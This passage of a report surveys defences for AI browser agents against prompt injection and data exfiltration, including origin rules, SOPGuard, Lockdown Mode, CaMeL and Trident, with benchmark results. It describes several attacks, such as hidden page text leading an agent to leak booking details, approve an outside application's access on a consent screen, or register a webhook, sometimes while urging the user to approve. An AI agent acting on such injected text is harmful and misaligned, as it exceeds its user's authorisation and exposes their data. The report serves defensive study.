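Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that extends the same-origin policy to the agent's context. Whenever the agent's tools load a page, the browser adds that page's origin to a list for the chat. It does the same for attachments, and counts each file as a different origin. The list then determines which requests the agent can make:

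- **No origin:** the agent can make requests freely.
- **One origin:** it can make requests only to that origin.
- **Several origins:** it cannot make any requests.

The last restriction exists because nobody can determine which of several origins influenced the model's output. The rule treats all of them as influences, so it needs no judgement from a model or a user. It would stop the leaks in SOPBench, where booking details from an airline ended up on Reddit, because the agent could no longer send anything to either site once its context contained text from both.

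It would also stop many ordinary tasks, including any that begin with a web search. Search results contain text from many sites, and the search terms can leak data. Trail of Bits therefore treats search as a tool with multiple origins, which the agent can use only while its context contains no content from any origin.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon and book it. The context starts with no origins, so the agent can search. The search results add text from travel sites, airlines and advertisers to the context. After that, the agent can name the cheapest flight but cannot open the airline's page or buy a ticket.

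The user could start a new chat and name the airline. The agent would then have only one origin in its context and could book the flight there, as long as the airline did not send customers to another company's site to pay. The lasagne request would fail even sooner, because after reading the recipe, the agent could make requests only to the recipe site and could not open the shop.

Trail of Bits calls this approach flexible if well designed, but that seems optimistic because so many tasks involve two websites. The approach suits an agent that works on one site at a time, though even then the rule permits the attack in the hostile review, because the agent can still make requests to the shop. Trail of Bits lists the approach as a long-term proposal that needs more research, and reports no test of how many tasks it would block.

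Trail of Bits' shorter-term suggestions include a separate tool for each service, such as one that works only with Gmail. This limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but a general assistant might need dozens of such tools. Another suggestion is to show the user the exact text that a page or attachment passes to the model, which would expose hidden instructions. Trail of Bits expects this to help with short texts but become "security theater" with long ones, since few people will read them.

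These rules also depend on the security of the browser that enforces them. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source software Chrome is built on, that are weeks or months behind on security updates. An injected instruction could send the agent to a page that exploits an unfixed bug and takes over the browser.

### SOPGuard tracks where text came from

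SOPBench presents a system called SOPGuard, which tries to identify the sites that influenced a piece of text rather than assume that all of them did. SOPGuard keeps a database of what the agent has read and written. Each entry records some text, the origins it came from and any earlier entries the agent used to produce it.

In SOPBench's attack on airline bookings through Reddit, the database might contain these entries once the agent has drafted a reply to the attacker's comment:

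| Entry | Text | Origins | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Booking details | Airline | – |
| 2 | Comment | Reddit | – |
| 3 | Draft reply | Airline, Reddit | 1 and 2 |

SOPGuard labels the first two entries when the agent reads the pages. For the third, it combines the labels of the entries that the reply draws on. If a text *x* depends on a set of earlier entries *J*, its origins are the union of theirs:

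O(*x*) = ⋃ O(*j*), for every *j* in *J*

Before the agent types anything into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's origin. If any differ, it stops the agent and displays a warning that names the sites, with buttons to approve or deny the transfer. The draft reply has an airline label, so the user sees a warning. If the reply were based only on the comment, it would have only the Reddit label, and the agent would type it without a warning.

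Wang and colleagues let the user decide whether to allow a transfer between sites because many transfers are legitimate, such as sending a delivery address to a friend on Discord. They compare an approved transfer to copying and pasting by hand.

With SOPGuard added, BrowserOS leaked no data in a repeat run of SOPBench, either under attack or in the frame experiment, where the unprotected browser had leaked data every time.

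On four sets of tasks, the researchers found no statistically significant change in how well the agent performed with SOPGuard. Tasks took slightly longer, by between 2.07% and 5.79%. The average time rose from 132.4 to 135.1 seconds at the lower end and from 54.9 to 58.1 seconds at the upper end. SOPGuard also makes extra calls to the model, which cost money.

The zero measures how well SOPGuard intercepts transfers and depends on the user then refusing the bad ones. Someone who clicks "Approve" on the Reddit warning still publishes their booking. The runtime figures don't measure how often people would have to answer warnings in everyday use. In the lasagne task, the agent copies each ingredient from the recipe site into the shop's search box, so a user might see a warning for every one. Chrome's origin sets would allow all of these transfers without asking the user, because both sites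 belong to the task.

SOPGuard uses the exact definition of an origin, under which example.com and www.example.com are different origins. If a company spreads its service over several host names, the agent could therefore trigger warnings by moving data within what looks to the user like one website.

A more basic weakness is that SOPGuard relies on the agent's own model to identify which earlier entries a new text came from. CaMeL's interpreter copies labels mechanically as a program runs, but a browser agent writes free text, and no program records where each sentence came from. The browser could instead label every new text with every site in the history, but then even the harmless Reddit reply would carry the airline's label and trigger a warning.

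Wang and colleagues measured how closely the model's origin labels matched those of human annotators. Their score divides the number of origins named by both the model and the annotators by the number named by either. If a text came from an airline and a bank and the model named only the bank, the score would be 0.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 when the history contained two to ten sites. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower, so SOPGuard may not suit browsers that run on weaker models.

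Some labelling errors are harmless. If the agent is about to type text labelled as coming from a bank into Reddit, that label alone triggers a warning, even if the model has missed other labels. A leak goes unnoticed only if the model drops every label that differs from the destination, and an attacker has a reason to cause that error. In 100 test cases, the researchers tried attacks aimed at both the labelling and the agent. Hand-written attacks hardly raised the rate of leaks. Attacks improved by trial and error raised it slightly but needed many more attempts. The researchers accept that stronger attacks may be possible.

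SOPGuard's check applies when the agent writes text into a page. Agents can also leak data by opening a URL that contains it, as in the chat leaks that Trail of Bits demonstrated, so a complete system would also need something like Chrome's check on URLs. The hostile review would get past SOPGuard too, because the labels match when the agent reads the customer's address on the shop's site and posts it in a review there.

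### Lockdown Mode closes outbound channels

Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's strictest setting, still lets content from different websites mix in the model's context but restricts how data can leave. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented the setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI describes the limits as deterministic, meaning that software applies them regardless of the model's input or output.

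With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It also cannot display images in ordinary answers, which blocks the route that EchoLeak used in Copilot. The mode also turns off agent mode, Deep Research, file downloads, and network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing tool.

These limits turn ChatGPT back into something close to a reading assistant. It can summarise an airline's baggage rules from a stored page, but any fares it finds may be out of date, and it cannot book a flight. OpenAI designed the mode for people such as executives and security teams, and says most users do not need it.

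According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong when the mode is on, and the mode does not change the network access of Codex, the coding agent. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which will be tempting when it causes a task to fail.

In big organisations, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable the apps that connect ChatGPT to other services, so these apps are the largest remaining gap. Administrators choose which actions to allow. OpenAI considers reading from a trusted app less risky than writing to one, because reading can supply data to steal but leaves nothing behind for an attacker to see. Writing is most dangerous where an administrator cannot be sure who will see the result. For example, a comment in a shared document can leak data if an outsider can open the document.

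Fixed limits can also contain mistakes. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass and a Claude Dispatch Flaw* (2026) attributes the bypass reported in November to the security company Check Point.

### Dots and the cloud browser

Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, use what OpenAI calls a cloud browser, which runs on the company's computers. Notebookcheck reports that this browser has its own cookies and logins and does not access the user's open tabs, history, saved passwords or existing sessions. The browser built into ChatGPT's desktop application also keeps its own data, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Both browsers resemble Brave's separate profile, and both protect the user less once the user logs in to a site in them.

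OpenAI has steadily made logging in easier. In July 2026, OpenAI told users in *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* to use only public websites that did not require signing in or payment. By August, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, users could sign in themselves, and the browser saved the cookies so that ChatGPT could return to the session. The saved logins for dots followed in December.

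By default, ChatGPT needs the user's approval to open a new site. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve addresses that seem safe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. Brave doesn't ask about each site because it believes that frequent prompts teach people to ignore them. It asks only about actions that the checker flags, so the user may never see a prompt for a bad action that the checker misses.

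Site permissions do not limit what information the agent can carry from one approved site to another. In the lasagne task, the user would approve the recipe site and the shop, and those permissions alone would not stop the agent from typing the delivery address into a comment box on the recipe site.

Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that the user must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. If the plumber wants a bank transfer, the user therefore has to make it, and has a chance to notice a wrong account number. OpenAI also designed dots to ask before a payment or booking, and lets users set custom rules for what a dot may do.

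OpenAI secures the persistent agents that its own staff use partly by giving each agent a separate identity, according to its developer guidance. An agent with its own account can have fewer permissions than the employee it works for, whereas a personal agent that signs in to a website as its user has all of that user's permissions there.

Memory carries across the boundaries that these browsers set for cookies. Xcelcor reports that a dot and ChatGPT share memories, and that users cannot view, edit or delete a dot's individual memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but does not erase the memories the dot already has. A user who suspects chat-memory poisoning can clear a site's cookies and block the site, but cannot check what the dot still remembers from it.

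## How well the separations hold and what they cost

Designers usually support these separations with proofs or benchmark scores. A proof covers every possible attack, but only while its assumptions hold, such as correct labels on all the data. A benchmark tests a working program, but only against the attacks that the testers tried. A company could also publish a record of attacks and losses among its customers over months of use. Brave and Google include no such record in their accounts of their browser separations, and in May 2026 Brave was still offering its agent for "early testing".

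### Attacks adapted to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* broke filters and trained defences, but it did not test designs that control an agent's actions from outside the model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warned that confidence in those designs came mostly from tests against attacks written before the designs existed. They compared seven systems on paper, including CaMeL and FIDES, but ran only one, Progent.

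Progent uses ordinary software to check each tool call against rules about permitted tools and inputs, but a language model writes those rules from the user's request and can widen them after reading tool results. The researchers aimed their adaptive attack at this rule-writing model. They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent and ran eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, three times each.

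AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that its milder approach, meant to seem harmless to the rule-writing model, also made the agent less likely to follow its instructions. The low figure may therefore reflect the attack's weakness as much as Progent's strength. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds its own security tools on this kind of defence.

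*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with ten defences and five models. Another model rewrote each attack over six rounds, given only the success rates of earlier versions. The table gives some results for GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard and DataFilter screen incoming text, while the other four defences in the table restrict what the agent can do.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
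|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard had a perfect score until the attacker could adapt. Adapted attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time against CaMeL on any of the five models. DRIFT limits the agent to a plan derived from the user's request, but it also relies on a model to spot conflicting instructions, and adapting the attacks more than doubled their success rate against it. These results favour designs that control where a value may come from over designs that must recognise hostile text. Several of the researchers behind these results also built ROPE, so its good result needs independent confirmation.

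CaMeL adds less security when the model already resists most attacks, but it can still reduce task completion. On Claude Haiku 4.5, adapted attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time without a defence. CaMeL reduced this to 0.5%, but task completion fell from 70% to 40%. A bank might accept that loss because CaMeL's guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried, but someone comparing restaurants probably would not.

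### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

CaMeL fails many tasks because it must finish its plan before it reads anything. *Trident* (2026) measures these failures with ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on content the agent has not yet read. In one example, a manager forwards a caterer's email, and the user asks the agent to do what the email requests and pay from the team account. The agent cannot know whether it must pay a bill, answer a question or do both until the email has been read.

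With GPT-4.1 and no attack, an undefended agent completed about 86% of the tasks, while CaMeL completed 7.4% and FIDES 4.4%. Both defences stopped almost every attack. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs, its policy blocked a harmless action because the action depended on untrusted data.

Defenders of strict planning can reply that much of the web is more predictable than this benchmark. Foerster and colleagues found that routines such as closing cookie notices and recovering from a failed click recur in almost every browser task, so a developer can write them once. Some smaller open models also performed better when they planned ahead, by up to 19%. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) recommends complete plans for predictable interfaces, such as the forms in a content management system, where software can check the whole sequence before the agent acts on the site. It recommends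 step-by-step planning where the next page depends on data the agent has not seen. A company could use strict separation for routine forms, but this would not help with the caterer's email.

Another approach is to let the planner receive a small amount of information from what the reader has read. Trident's planner never sees untrusted text. It sends queries to a second model, which can answer only from a fixed set of choices. A third model writes the security rules from trusted inputs before the email is read. Like FIDES, Trident counts how many bits of information each answer can carry, and it deducts them from a budget.

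Trident completed 54% to 74% of attacked runs, depending on the model. If the user approved every request, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. A run cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with at most about $0.05 without a defence.

FIDES can also complete far more of these tasks if it may ask the user to approve actions its policy forbids. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it then completed 75% of attacked runs, compared with Trident's 64%. But in 90% of its runs, its planner read text derived from untrusted data, and after that only the user's review protected against a bad action. In Trident, even an approved action must satisfy limits that an administrator set beforehand.

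The researchers also used the proof assistant Lean to check a proof of Trident's guarantee. If the budgets total *B* bits, the attacker can choose among at most 2^*B* sequences of visible actions, and every action must stay within the administrator's limits. The budgets that the researchers derive from ordinary runs total at least 49 bits, which allows about 563 trillion sequences. A bound that large gives little assurance that the agent will do what the user wanted. The limits on individual actions provide most of the protection, and the budgets did not affect the main benchmark results because the researchers set them too high to matter.

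No design can fully secure a request such as "do what this email says". The user has named no action, so an attacker's instruction looks just like the ones the user asked the agent to follow. On the three ReplanInject tasks of this kind, 14% to 28% of attacks on Trident succeeded when the user approved everything. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested GPT-4o-mini without a defence. Adapted attacks succeeded 79% of the time when the user left the action open and 32% when the user specified everything. Users can reduce the risk by naming the action and the recipient, but they then do more of the work themselves.

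### A false price that passes every check

Even a perfect barrier against instructions lets false information through. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest hotel near the station on Friday, for no more than $200. A quarantined model reads three listings on a booking site and returns only a price for each. Hidden text in Hotel C's listing makes the model return the wrong price.

| Hotel | Price the reader returns | Price at checkout |
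|---|---|---|
| A | $120 | $120 |
| B | $135 | $135 |
| C | $95 | $185 |

The acting model compares the three numbers and books Hotel C. The user wanted a hotel booking, the agent is allowed to use the site, and the charge is under $200, so the payment goes through. The user pays $65 more than necessary. The acting model never saw the hidden text and chose correctly from the numbers it had.

*Trident* acknowledges this limit. In its invoice example, the account number must come from the company's records, but the amount comes from the email and only has to be under $5,000. A false summary is even harder to control because it may not lead to any action by the agent. Narisetty and colleagues point out that software for checking tool calls has nothing to check when an attack produces only text for the user to read.

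Typed outputs, which restrict the reading model's answer to a set format, are a partial remedy. They protect the acting model from instructions but not from false information. A price field that accepts only a whole number up to 200 cannot hold a persuasive paragraph, but it can hold a false price, such as 95. In *AgentSys* (2026), which tested this approach on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time, compared with 30.66% against an undefended agent. The rate rose to 2.06% when an automated attacker refined the attacks.

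Narrower permissions give more protection in this case. The software could refuse to pay unless the total at checkout matches the price the reader returned. The booking site calculates that total, so Hotel C's owner cannot change it with text in a listing, and the software would refuse to pay when the total came to $185. The $200 limit also means the user can lose at most $80 compared with booking Hotel A. Both protections work by comparing two numbers, so neither can check a summary of 40 hotel reviews, which has no checkout total.

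If the booking allows free cancellation, the user can also undo the mistake after noticing the charge. Being able to undo an action is a strong safeguard for bookings, drafts and deleted files that go to a recycle bin, but it does not help once an agent has sent a medical record to a stranger.

### Separating the proposal from the approval

Narrow permissions protect the user only if the software enforces them when an agent tries to get around them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested such enforcement with an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. In Jing's system, a planner drafts each action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the log.

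In Jing's test, the attacker already controlled the agent, so the results show what happens after an injection has succeeded. The attacks included 117 usable attempts to disguise a forbidden operation. The test also included 54 harmless tasks to measure how often the system interfered with legitimate work.

| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
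| Gate with text rules | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full four-role system | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full system and sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last step adds a sandbox, an operating-system restriction on which files the agent can change. It stopped three quarters of the attacks that the four roles had let through, but it also caused all the refusals of harmless work. Those refusals occurred because the sandbox blocked a temporary folder that the gate allowed the agent to use. Better configuration might therefore recover some of the lost usefulness without weakening security.

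The 7.7% figure comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect, which is close to the modelled rate, but they were not the five that the model had predicted. In one case, the sandbox let the agent delete a file on a different drive without any warning, which the model's assumptions ruled out. A benchmark can therefore get the overall rate right while misidentifying the weak points.

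Running the system also exposed four programming faults that design review had missed. In an early version, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval and then swap the file. Jing made each approval valid only once and only for the exact contents of the file.

Jing also tried telling three models to seek approval before dangerous actions, and they let through 90% to 100% of the disguised attacks. Those rates count every request for confirmation as granted, on the assumption that the agent may end up approving its own request. The rates would be lower if an attentive person answered the requests.

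### Approval screens that the agent can operate

A browser agent can approve its own request by clicking the approval button. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in an open-source browser agent. In one test, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A short note on the page presented an access review as a step holding up the work. The agent followed a link to a consent screen on another origin and clicked the button that gave an outside application access to the user's account.

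In the other test, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The guide led it to register an outside web address, where the service would send the account's billing events from then on. The unauthorised action went through in all 73 runs across the two tests. In 92 runs with a harmless note, the agent never attempted the action.

Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but the agent still approved access in 7 of 10 runs. On an earlier version of the pages, which labelled the hostile text as untrusted and used standard consent wording, the same instruction reduced approvals to 1 in 10 runs. A company that tested the instruction only on the labelled pages would have greatly overestimated how well it protected the agent.

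The defence that worked was a check by the service receiving the approval. Before the agent started, software recorded what the user's task authorised, such as giving a named application access to a named account, and the service rejected anything else. In all 70 attack runs with this check, the agent still followed the note, but the service rejected every attempt. All 73 runs in which the user had named the action succeeded. When the task named one account and the page requested another, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong one in all 5 runs, while GPT-5.5 refused in all 8.

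These figures come from Hossen's own test server, which did not ask the user to log in again before approving. The software that interpreted the task recognised only two forms of request, so the results do not show how well it would handle ordinary language. A real service would also need to identify when an agent was using the session and receive the user's authorisation separately. Testing in this set-up cannot establish how often such a check would block legitimate work in everyday use.

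If the agent can operate the approval screen, a click on "approve" proves only that someone or something had access to the user's session. The request should therefore appear where the agent cannot click, such as on the user's phone or in a part of the browser outside its control. OpenAI's requirement that the user take over for money transfers follows this principle.

Moving the button does not protect a user who trusts the agent's advice. In 49 of the 53 protected runs with a consent screen, the service refused the access the attacker had requested, but the agent's final answer then told the user to approve it.

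### How people answer confirmation requests

Many of these designs ultimately rely on a person to refuse a bad action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people do this. In the study, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

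The participants who set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those who approved every action, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. The participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

This result complicates the usual account of confirmation fatigue, in which people approve carelessly because they see too many prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports that account. In 80 of the 290 reports it examined, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, which the study attributes to decision fatigue. Prompts that showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files contributed to the incidents in 31 reports, some of them among the same 80. *Let the Agent Do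 It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish work more than trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

Brave does not ask about each site because it worries about such fatigue. That is a sensible reason to ask less often, but Brave offers no measurements, and Yan's participants approved more of the excessive actions even though they saw fewer prompts. Fewer prompts help only if people can understand what each one would have them agree to.

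Trident's perfect result with human review assumes that the user catches every hostile approval request, but users can miss even a clear one after a long run of harmless requests. On ReplanInject, Trident asked for approval about once per attacked run, and the user saw the attacker's action in 6.7% of those runs. Suppose that one task in 1,000 contains an attack and that the user gets one request per task. About one request in 15,000 would then be hostile.

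*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether an action can be undone and requiring extra confirmation when it cannot. An agent could then save a draft or make a cancellable booking without interrupting the user, but would need confirmation before sending a payment or sharing a medical record. For many tools, a developer can decide in advance which actions are reversible, so nothing the agent has read would affect whether the user is asked to confirm.
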